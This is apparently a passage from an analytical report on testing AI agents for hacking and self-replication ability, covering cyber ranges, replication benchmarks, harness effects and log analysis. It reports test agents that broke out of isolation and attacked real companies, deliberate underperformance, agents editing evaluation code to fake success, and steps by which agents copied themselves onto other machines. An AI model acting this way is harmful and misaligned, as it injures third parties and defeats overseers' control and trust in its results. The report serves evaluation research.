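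The two older ranges err in the other direction, by making attacks easier than they would be on a defended network. The attacker starts with access to the network, nobody is watching it, and a model isn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm, so a clumsy agent can keep trying. Even a modest defence could change the result over a long attack. If a security team had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of detecting and ending the attack at each of the 32 steps, only about 19% of otherwise successful attacks would get through, and a success rate of 60% would fall to 12%. AISI accordingly limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks to which an attacker already has access.

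### A network with no planted way in

The designers of the earlier ranges had built in a route for the agent to find, which was a form of help because it guaranteed that a solution existed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security and no planted route. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The agents began with a connection to the network and no login details. Their only instruction was to gain administrative control of the part of the network that held the simulated company's research.

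GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. That run cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive said the institute had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer.

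The agents formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. In 2025, language models could not do the tasks that Incalmo's programs handled, even one at a time. By November 2026, two models were making their own tools.

Software on Zero Energy's machines automatically looked for and blocked suspicious activity. But Zorz lists several ways in which the range was still easier to attack than a well-run company network when the agents got their perfect scores. No security team or AI system responded to the attack. AISI had to switch off one group of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the machines lacked recent security updates. A misconfigured router also let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

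The lack of a security team matters more because the runs were long. Defenders would have had 15 hours to notice the attack in a median run with GPT-6.2 Astra, and most of two days with GPT-6 Astra. However, AISI expects that a better harness, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve the results.

Decisions already rest on tests like this one. OpenAI classes a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. According to Constantin, AISI said the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet that threshold. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, so the results measure capability and don't show whether the public versions would refuse such tasks.

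GPT-6 Astra has a perfect record on one range but fails on some other targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests on real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any rated Elite. In scenarios that require a complete attack, with planning and recovery from failures, the average success rate was 59% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 22 narrower challenges, some of which involve evading defences, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 at least once.

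### Overstatement and early warning

In 2025, the Incalmo results obtained with the toolkit greatly overstated what a model could do alone. Anyone who took "nine out of ten networks" as a measure of the models' own ability would have been wrong about nearly all of those networks. The January follow-up showed that they would still have been wrong about five of nine.

The results can also be read as about a year's warning. They showed that models could already direct a long attack if something else carried it out, so the missing skill was execution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had that skill on one familiar network in January 2026, Mythos Preview finished a 32-step attack in April, and the two Astra models broke into a hardened network in November. An evaluator who had dismissed the 2025 scores as a product of the toolkit would have had less time to prepare.

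Both readings can be true, because the first concerns the unaided model of the day and the second concerns that model's successors. A person could also use the model and the toolkit together. In that case the toolkit is realistic help, since Singer and colleagues published their code so that defenders could use it too. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the consultancy Booz Allen, argues that the risk increasingly comes from the whole system of model, harness and tools, and that testing a model in isolation understates it. The score with the toolkit is the closer estimate of what an attacker with both could do, after a discount for the tools that fit only the test.

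The case for early warning is weaker than it looks from the sequence of dates. AISI's ranges are not the Incalmo networks, so there is no single network that models first solved with the toolkit and later solved reliably without it. The Equifax simulation comes closest, with two successes in five trials without the toolkit.

A large gap also does not always close quickly. The gap for navigation agents that choose among waypoints hardly changed between 2022 and 2026. A high score with high-level actions is a warning only if the missing skill is likely to improve. In hacking, that skill was mostly programming and technical knowledge, which AI companies were training hard for other reasons. In 2025 there was good reason to expect it to improve soon, although nobody could have predicted when from the toolkit results.

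### When test agents reached real systems

None of these tests directly shows whether an agent that can break into a simulated network can break into a real one. In 2026, several evaluations accidentally produced some evidence on this because agents in hacking exercises had access to the open internet.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment, and had then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found, in which the agent was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

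- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Across four runs, it obtained login details and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the agent used stolen credentials to get into a security company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets after failing to reach the fictional one, and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

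In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

The incidents show that skill in simulation carries over to weakly defended systems. The Claude models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and needed no new vulnerability. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its July report had noticed the intrusions, so a range without active defenders is more realistic for targets like these than it seems.

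The incidents are much weaker evidence of how often an agent would succeed against a particular organisation. Anthropic reported break-ins but not how many attempts on real systems failed, so there is no success rate to compare with a range score. The research model's one success came after it had scanned thousands of targets. A range scores the agent on a single network, whereas an attacker who will settle for any victim can skip the well-defended ones. A range score could therefore understate the danger from such an attacker and overstate the danger to a well-defended bank. OpenAI's incident is stronger evidence about difficult targets, because its models had to find a new vulnerability before they could reach anything outside.

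AISI had its own incident a few days later, in a test where it had given its agents internet access so that they would have the resources of a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

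These cases involved some of the defenders that most of the ranges lacked. One careful person stopped the attack on the open-source project, and AISI found no evidence of real harm, though it said the margin had been narrow in several cases. The automated defences in Anthropic's case did less well. The registry's security system removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour, but the 15 systems had already run it by then.

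Ranges also measure skill in a setting where attacking is the assignment, and a model might hold back from a target it knows to be real. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the models' belief that they were in a simulation, but it retracted much of that explanation in September. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued in most of its re-runs. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. It also tested its public models' safeguards and found that the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, which block hacking requests, would have stopped the three main incidents.

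AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after its incident and resumed most of its evaluations around the end of September. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists monitoring during the tests and tighter limits on internet access among the changes. Those limits also change the action interface. An agent that cannot look up a vulnerability or download a tool has less help than a real attacker, so its score may now underestimate what it could do in a real attack.

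## Autonomous replication tests with simulated banks and cloud providers

An agent that can break into a computer may also be able to install a copy of itself there. Autonomous replication is the ability of an AI system to make working copies of itself and spread them to other computers without human help. A developer can switch off a model in its own data centre, but would have to find and disable every copy running elsewhere. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025), which introduces tests for autonomous replication, describes possible results ranging from a nuisance, such as a persistent spam bot, to costly cyberattacks.

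A fully realistic test could cause what evaluators want to prevent, because the agent would have to deceive a real bank and its copies would run on strangers' machines. Even tests with a narrower goal can go wrong, as AISI found in July 2026 when agents in a hacking exercise acted against real people. RepliBench therefore runs in a closed environment, with simulated payment processors, cloud providers and other services where possible. It measures whether an agent can replicate, not whether it would choose to. Other tests examine that choice, such as a scenario described in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) in which agents run services that an automated process keeps shutting down.

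### Four domains and 86 tasks

To decide what to test, the Institute adapted fault tree analysis, an engineering method that starts from an event and works back to the conditions that would bring it about. This produced four domains:

- Obtaining weights: the agent copies a model's weights from a server with weaker or stronger protection.
- Replicating onto compute: it sets up a working copy on other machines. In one family of tasks, the copy then has to do the same.
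- Obtaining resources: it gets the money or computing power that copies need. Tasks include opening a cloud account, with simulated email and text-message checks, and passing a bank-style identity check.
- Persistence: it keeps its access to the machines for long periods without coming back under human control.

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland et al., 2025) groups 86 tasks from these domains into 20 families. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 15 of the 20 families, and 9 in their hardest variants. To pass, a model needed a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

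That is a low bar for a single try. If tries are independent, an agent that succeeds at a task 6.7% of the time, or once in 15 tries, reaches it. That agent would complete two such tasks in a row, each on the first try, only about once in 220 runs. Allowing ten tries is reasonable for opening a cloud account, where a failure does little harm, but more generous for copying weights from a guarded server, where the first failed attempt may set off an alarm.

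The models were good at tasks with well-defined interfaces, such as navigating a cloud provider's website, renting a suitable machine and sending cryptocurrency. They also had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. But they failed the identity check completely, and struggled to set up copies that would keep running and to get past more realistic weight protections.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded on these less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. Models were still better at getting money and computing power than at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. These are the report's latest results, and no RepliBench scores for 2026 models appear to be public.

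### From parts to the whole

RepliBench tests the parts of replication separately. The AI Security Institute concludes that a model probably can't replicate if it can't do all the parts, and that it might still be unable to replicate even if it can do them all.

Simple arithmetic supports the asymmetry. Suppose replication requires several parts, and part i succeeds with probability pᵢ. Then, however the parts depend on one another,

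$$\max\Bigl(0,\ 1-\sum_i (1-p_i)\Bigr)\ \le\ P(\text{whole})\ \le\ \min_i p_i$$

The right-hand side is the success rate of the weakest part, which the whole can't exceed. If a model never passes the identity check and replication really requires it, the model never replicates. The left-hand side adds up the chances of failure. With four parts at 90% each, the whole succeeds at least 60% of the time. With 20 parts at 90% each, the guaranteed minimum is zero, and multiplying the chances of success, as in the first section's formula, gives about 12%.

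Even these limits assume, perhaps too optimistically, that an agent completes each part as often in a sequence as in a separate test. Each separate test starts from a state that the designers prepared, with the earlier steps done correctly, whereas in a real attempt the agent has to continue from the results of its own earlier steps.

### Whole attempts in 2026

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems could not combine in sequence the abilities needed for a loss of control, over long periods and in real environments. Three months later, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the non-profit Palisade Research, reported a test that combined several of these abilities. The researchers told agents to break into a server and install a working copy of a model there, along with its harness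 and instructions. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

These results are for the commercial models and exclude runs in which the model refused the task, which is reasonable for a test of ability.

| Model | Released | Runs without a refusal | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 81% |
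| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 33% |

All of these models broke into the server at high rates, so most of the difference between them came from the copying step. The 2025 models' low scores fit the lopsided conclusion. Two models had scored above 60% on RepliBench's separate tasks by that summer, but two leading models released that year almost never completed this sequence. The tests differ, so the comparison is loose.

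The commercial models couldn't copy their own weights, which stay on their developers' servers, so they installed an open-weight Qwen model instead, while the Qwen models copied themselves. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of runs. The larger Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the server in 64% of runs but produced a working copy in only 19%. The biggest drop in success came when the agent handed the job to a second agent, which often failed to find the files it was supposed to copy. A list of separate skills could easily leave out that handover.

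In a further run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine in Canada through three others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. Each copy had to find and exploit a different weakness. The run shows that a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed. In separate tests of Qwen3.5-122B, the second link of a chain succeeded 9% of the time and the third 6%.

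A 6% success rate can be enough for replication to spread, even though it would be poor on most other tasks. A population grows if each copy makes more than one new copy on average before someone shuts it down, which takes about 17 attempts per copy at 6%. A low score is therefore reassuring only if attempts are costly, suitable targets are scarce, or defenders react quickly.

The targets in this test were easy. Each had a single, simple weakness and no defences, and each could run the model. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive security quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. The agents also started on a machine that already held the weights, so they didn't have to steal them.

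### Television boxes and an open door

Anthropic tested whether replication needs powerful computers. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that a model with nine billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got a model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. The researchers also split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this setup worked, though slowly.

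A separate experiment tested the whole sequence on eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. An agent on one of them had to find the others, copy itself over and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. This is the clearest evidence that a model can do individual steps without being able to complete the whole sequence, because the same study tested both. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

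Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the experiment was rigged to succeed. Nolan reports that he pointed out that the researchers' software launched the agents, that the agents were told to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The first two points matter little if the worry is a person who releases such an agent on purpose, since that person would also launch it and tell it to spread. The third is more serious because gaining access to a machine is a necessary part of the task. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) likewise notes that the tests left out some security steps.

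Air and colleagues did include a break-in, but on servers with powerful processors. Neither study tested whether an agent could break into a television box and copy itself there. Inferring that ability by combining their results would repeat the mistake of treating parts as a whole.

Another experiment helped the agent in a different way, by giving it ready-made helper tools for the last stage, replication. These tools are high-level actions in the sense of the first section. According to a summary by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research, the agent found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited them about 53% of the time and replicated 88% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives the overall rate of about 37%. If replication succeeded only 40% of the time without the tools (an invented figure), the overall rate would fall to 17%.

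### Ways around a failed part

The other half of the Institute's conclusion, that failing one part rules out replication, holds only if that part has no substitute. Identity checks looked like a serious barrier in 2025 because an agent that can't pass them has trouble opening a bank account or renting a server. The agents in the Palisade test took over a server instead, so they didn't need money or identity documents.

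The other parts have substitutes too. An open-weight model doesn't have to steal its weights, because anyone can download them. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, agents decided to download the weights instead of copying them from their own machine. A human accomplice could pass the identity check, and Black and colleagues allow that replication might emerge sooner with human assistance. An agent could also copy only its harness and keep paying for access to a commercial model, although the model's developer could cut it off.

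A fault tree can include substitutes as alternative branches. If an agent can get a server by renting with probability r₁ or by breaking in with probability r₂, and the two are independent, it gets one with probability

$$1-(1-r_1)(1-r_2)$$

With renting at 0% and breaking in at 64%, the overall estimate is 64%, but a tree that omitted breaking in would give 0%. Inferring that an agent would fail the whole task because it failed one part is therefore only as reliable as the list of alternatives, and nobody can be sure that the list is complete.

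A simulated service can also be easier or harder to use than the real one. RepliBench's cloud provider checks an email address and a phone number, while a real one may also look for signs of fraud and suspend the account a week later. The AI Security Institute says its tasks are simplified versions of the real actions. Passing them is therefore weaker evidence that a model could perform those actions in the real world. A model that fails the simple identity check would presumably fail a strict one, so a failure is stronger evidence that it couldn't.

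However, some models failed for reasons that had little to do with ability. They noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue, claimed to have finished without doing anything, or skipped steps that seemed unethical. Others stopped early despite instructions not to.

Failing results also go out of date. In the identity check, models had to produce a selfie and a matching photograph of a made-up identity document, and many tried to draw the document with simple graphics code. The AI Security Institute expected scores to improve substantially because better image generators had come out after the test.

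### How a review grades the evidence

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could let AI systems escape human control. Three of the reviewers rated each study on three questions and settled disagreements by majority vote:

- Construct validity: does the test measure the ability it claims to measure?
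- Content validity: does it cover the whole of that ability?
- External validity: would the result hold in the real world?

The possible ratings were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient". A study's evidence counted as speculative if the study received even one "insufficient", weak if most of its ratings were "proceed with caution", and strong if most were "reasonable". The reviewers then noted whether the evidence was for or against the ability.

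RepliBench was rated "reasonable" for construct validity and "proceed with caution" on the other two criteria. Because its models couldn't complete every part of replication, the reviewers counted it as weak evidence against autonomous replication. A 2025 study by Pan and colleagues got the same three ratings, but the reviewers counted it as weak evidence in favour. Its agents had direct access to the target machine, and one Qwen model copied itself in 70% of attempts. With one study providing weak evidence on each side, the overall grade was "speculative".

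The ratings seem fair, but the conflict between the two studies comes partly from the grading. An agent can be good at copying itself to a machine it already controls and bad at passing an identity check, so both results can be true. RepliBench's negative result concerned models from early 2025 and is weak evidence about their successors, while a demonstration that a model can copy itself remains valid as newer models appear. Uuk and colleagues describe the two studies as complementary and warn that their evidence lags behind the newest systems.

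The reviewers stopped searching for studies in August 2025, so neither of the 2026 studies above counts towards the grade. If the Palisade test received the same ratings as Pan and colleagues' study, there would be two weak studies in favour and one against, and their rules would probably raise the grade to "weakly plausible".

None of the 19 studies earned a "reasonable" rating for external validity. The reviewers think this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous abilities, because no responsible researcher would run a fully realistic test. A middling rating may therefore reflect the limits of safe testing as much as any limit of the models.

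### A simulated business and a real shop

Earning money is one part of replication that researchers can test safely in the real world. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that agents could soon pay for their own operation without human involvement. Such an agent could rent servers indefinitely without having to break into any.

Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, made Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business for agents to run, and helped Anthropic run a real one. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, under the name Claudius. Its instructions were to make a profit by buying popular products from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. According to Willison, its tools included notes, web search and a way to talk to customers through the office's messaging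 system.

Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, far below cost. At one point it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It got a web browser, a customer database and an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before it quoted them. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

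Some of the early losses were probably due to the interface, since an agent that can't see what an item cost may easily sell it at a loss. But the experiment can't show how much the new tools helped, because the model and the instructions also changed and employees had grown tired of pressing for discounts.

Other failures remained in the second phase, even with the better tools:

- An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and a second agent that acted as its manager were ready to agree, until another employee told them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts.
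- After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the employee who had reported it as a security officer, at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's legal minimum.
- During a vote on a name for the manager agent, Claudius accepted an unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted. It then announced that a human employee was the new chief executive.

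In a simulation, software plays the customers and suppliers, so they can cause only the problems that the designers or their models come up with. The shop had to deal with real laws, real theft and inventive people who had months to look for weaknesses. Anthropic says it opened the shop partly because of this variety of unexpected situations.

These failures had little to do with the interface. Claudius could have used its browser to look up the law on onion contracts, and it needed no extra tool to ask for evidence of a vote. Anthropic suspects that the models' training to be helpful made them behave like a friend who wants to be nice. Adding a manager didn't solve this, because the manager ran on the same model. The manager refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to go easy on customers but approved about eight times as many.

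The agents in the real shop also had human help that a replicating agent would lack. People delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and got the agents out of awkward deals. Claudius had no access to a payment system, so it had to go through a human for every purchase. The shop therefore did not test whether an agent could get a financial institution to accept it as a customer, which was the hardest step for the models in RepliBench.

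The shop also didn't need to earn enough to keep a model running. Partway through one quarter, the manager agent put revenue at $2,649. Renting one high-end processor at an assumed $2 an hour would cost about $4,400 a quarter, and an agent would have to pay that out of profit.

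## How dangerous-capability evaluations can allow for the interface

The agents in Anthropic's shop had people to stack the shelves, and the agents in most of the hacking tests attacked networks that nobody was guarding. Designers of dangerous-capability evaluations have to decide how much of this help to leave in, and their choice can turn a harmless result into an alarming one. Some evaluators want to give the model the strongest harness available, some want to give it the interface it would have in the threat being evaluated, and some want to test several levels of help and report the range of results.

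### Testing with the strongest harness

A company has limited time to test a model before release, while users have months afterward to find better ways of working with it. Testing only with a plain terminal shows what the model can do for its least inventive users. If a determined user could build a better harness, or a later model could do without one, a high score with that help shows a future danger. With the Incalmo toolkit, for instance, models achieved results about a year before later models achieved them without it.

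OpenAI comes closest to this position. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to measuring "the full extent of model capabilities" before it deploys a model. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remains the foundation of its approach. On the same day, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations. That document treats the result of a single round of elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling", because harnesses and elicitation techniques keep improving. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the intention not to underestimate a model's full capabilities among the elements that companies' policies share.

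In practice, though, nobody knows in advance which harness is the strongest.

### Three harnesses for the same questions

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, published a controlled comparison in June. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that call for web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Five models attempted 139 questions from its two easier levels, three times each, with three harnesses:

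- ReAct is a single loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting.
- Planner-actor-rater splits the work into three roles. One divides up the task, one carries out the parts with tools, and one reviews progress and can ask for a revision.
- Planner-then-executor has the model write a complete plan without using any tools, then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

On the harder of the two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater, a difference of 28 points. These figures exclude runs that ended early because of a fault in the provider's software. If those runs count as wrong answers, the difference is 14 points.

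The harnesses also differed in their tools. ReAct had a web browser instead of the search tool the other two had, and it had no text editor. In Starace's statistical model, the two harnesses with identical tools helped Opus by nearly the same amount, although they organise the work quite differently. The tools may therefore explain a good part of the 28 points.

No harness was best for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the harder questions with planner-then-executor, at 86%, and that was also its cheapest option. With the same harness, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 22.6% on the easier questions. For Opus, the choice of harness changed the score on the easier questions by just 3 points. Evaluators can therefore identify only the strongest harness tried so far with a given model on tasks of a given difficulty, which fits OpenAI's decision to treat its results as a lower bound.

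Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness. On the easier questions, the gap shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus. On the harder ones, it was 26, 22 and 28 points for the same three models, so better models did not reliably need less help. But all five models ran with their reasoning mode off, and the questions were harmless, so these gaps may be a different size in a hacking test with a reasoning model.

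Few evaluations include a comparison like this. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models in its time-horizon study and did less tuning for the others, and that METR regards its published horizons as reasonable lower bounds. The study recommends running at least one alternative harness, which is enough to show whether a score depends heavily on the harness.

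### Testing with the interface of the threat

The best argument for matching the interface to the threat is that an unrealistic interface can produce misleading scores. If a test gives the agent a map of the network it is attacking, which no attacker has, the score describes an attack that can't happen. A company that acts on that score may withhold a useful model or spend its safety budget on the wrong problem.

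Google DeepMind aims to test a model with "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in force since April. It chooses these to represent the systems that people will probably build with the model, given the specific threats it has identified.

Anthropic adopted a similar rule in 2024 and has since dropped it. Its first policy set fixed quantities, such as 1% of computing power for elicitation. In October 2024 it replaced them with a requirement to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, has no specific rule on elicitation. Anthropic promises only to put "significant effort into investigating" the case for risk and to share what it finds. Readers cannot tell from the policy how much help a particular test will include.

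Companies partly settle which interface a test should use when they define their danger thresholds. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns people with a basic technical background who want to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Another concerns teams that have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes and want to develop a new one. Such a team could commission a custom harness, but the individual probably could not. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking includes a "tool-augmented model" that finds and exploits unknown flaws in hardened systems without human intervention. A test for that threshold should therefore give the model tools but no human guidance.

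The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, combines the two positions. Signatories agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to match at least the tools the model will have in its expected use and the abilities of people who might misuse it.

Matching an attacker's efforts works for misuse, but the code also covers loss of control, which Uuk and colleagues note is one of four systemic risks that companies must assess. In that case there may be no attacker, and the relevant help is whatever the agent finds around it or can build. OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication covers both a model that acts on explicit instructions and one that acts on its own initiative. Evaluators can fairly provide a toolkit written by people when they test whether a model can replicate on instruction, but when they test whether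 it can do so on its own initiative, the agent should have to make its own tools.

To match an evaluation to the threat, evaluators must also guess what attackers will do. Google DeepMind acknowledges that "other actors may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than it puts into assessing risk, and concludes that evaluations should be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does. The relevant setting for AI research is the company itself, so it can also look at how much its models are speeding up its own work.

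### Reporting a range

Neither of these approaches shows how much of a score depends on the help. Evaluators can measure this by testing a model both with and without the toolkit. A model that succeeds 90% of the time with the toolkit but 10% without it is dangerous mainly when used by someone who has the toolkit, while one that succeeds 50% of the time either way is roughly as dangerous whoever uses it. Testing both ways also shows evaluators which missing skill to watch for in the next model.

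Starace's advice to run a second harness is a modest version of this position, and ARC Prize already publishes labelled results from two harnesses on its games. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, give related advice to organisations that run several AI agents. They recommend testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm, and looking for agreement between methods such as simulations, observational data and attempts to break the system.

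A range takes more work to produce and is open to abuse, since a company that wants to release a model can quote the low figure and a critic can quote the high one. It is still the best basis for a release decision, because it includes the measurements that both of the other positions require. But the evaluators have to agree before the test which end of the range applies to each decision.

### A missed danger against a false alarm

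A simple calculation helps with that choice. Let p be the probability that releasing the model without safeguards leads to a serious loss L. Safeguards cost C and prevent a fraction e of the loss. They are worth having if

$$p > \frac{C}{e \times L}$$

Suppose that blocking hacking requests costs $10 million and would prevent 80% of a $500 million loss. Blocking is worth the cost if the probability of the loss is above 10/(0.8 × 500), or 2.5%. A $1 billion pause in development would cost more than the loss itself, so it would not be worth it at any probability. It is reasonable to base cheap precautions on the upper estimate, but expensive ones need support from the lower estimate or a much larger possible loss.

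Missed dangers and false alarms both do harm that is hard to measure in dollars. Once a company has published a model's weights it can't recall them, so a missed danger is permanent. If it offers the model only through its own servers, it can add safeguards later, so the mistake is partly reversible. False alarms can lead to filters against hacking that get in the way of people who defend networks, and evaluators who raise too many may be ignored when the danger is real.

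For the most severe risks, L is so large that the formula would justify nearly any precaution on almost no evidence, so companies also need a minimum standard of evidence. OpenAI sets a low one. It has treated models as crossing a threshold, even without direct evidence, when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. Uuk and colleagues recommend steady investment in better evaluations, but they also warn regulators with limited resources against neglecting risks with stronger evidence.

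### Reading what the agent did

A score can also be wrong however much help the agent gets, and evaluators often can't detect the error without reading the logs, the records of what the agent received, did and produced. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, May 2026) collects examples of scores that were too high and scores that were too low.

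Some scores were too high. Agents in hacking tests had found the answers in online blogs, and agents on programming tasks had looked up later versions of the code in the project's history. Other agents had edited the evaluation code to report success.

Other scores were too low. In some benchmarks, tool-use errors accounted for more than half of failed tasks. A scoring bug in one of METR's task suites caused a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Graders also counted refusals as failures, although a refusal reveals little about ability. In one log, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should deliberately get physics questions wrong because it expected a penalty for doing too well.

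Agents also kept improving on simulated attacks as evaluators let them process more text, with about the same gain each time the limit grew by a given factor. Evaluators should treat this allowance as another kind of help, since a well-funded attacker can pay for more.

Kirgis and colleagues found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, where an agent acts as a customer-service worker who must follow the airline's policy while talking to a simulated customer. The errors included answer keys that contradicted the policy. Excluding the flawed tasks raised the average rate at which 13 models would succeed five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that the models averaged only about 1.6% on the flawed tasks, so those tasks were close to impossible.

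The search began with tasks that hardly any agent had passed, so it was much more likely to find tasks that were unfairly hard than ones that were unfairly easy. Evaluators should review successes as carefully as failures.

The logs also showed that customers who pushed for an exception talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the two models had similar scores.

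One objection to this kind of checking is that an agent that reaches the goal by an unforeseen route has still shown that it can reach the goal. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a test exists to predict behaviour elsewhere. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, whether the success should count depends on whether the route exists in the target setting. Using a password that a careless employee left in a file should count, because that is a route into many real companies, but using an answer that the grading program left on the machine should not.

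Reading logs takes time, and evaluators increasingly use language models to do it, which can introduce new errors. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend four steps:

1. Decide what the reading is meant to establish.
2. Check that the logs contain everything needed to establish it.
3. Compare the model's labels with human ones on logs that nobody used to write the instructions.
4. Work out how the labelled behaviour relates to success.

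If agents cheat mainly in runs that fail anyway, cheating has hardly raised the score. Three of the paper's authors work at the AI Security Institute, and one of them, Magda Dubois, led a more detailed guide to log analysis that the paper recommends.

### A procedure

These pieces fit together into a procedure that an evaluator could follow.

1. Describe the target setting: who launches the agent, what they know, what they can spend, whether they will guide it, and what it will be up against.
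2. List every kind of help in the test, including easily forgotten ones such as free restarts, a generous budget and a guarantee that a solution exists. For each, ask whether it exists in the target setting, who could build it and at what cost, and whether the model can build it.
3. Measure with and without each kind of help, keeping the tasks and the grading the same.
4. Run a random agent and a skilled person through the same interfaces. The random agent shows how far the interface gets without any skill, and the person shows whether the task is possible at all.
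5. Read the logs of successes and failures, fix what is wrong with the test, and repeat the affected runs.

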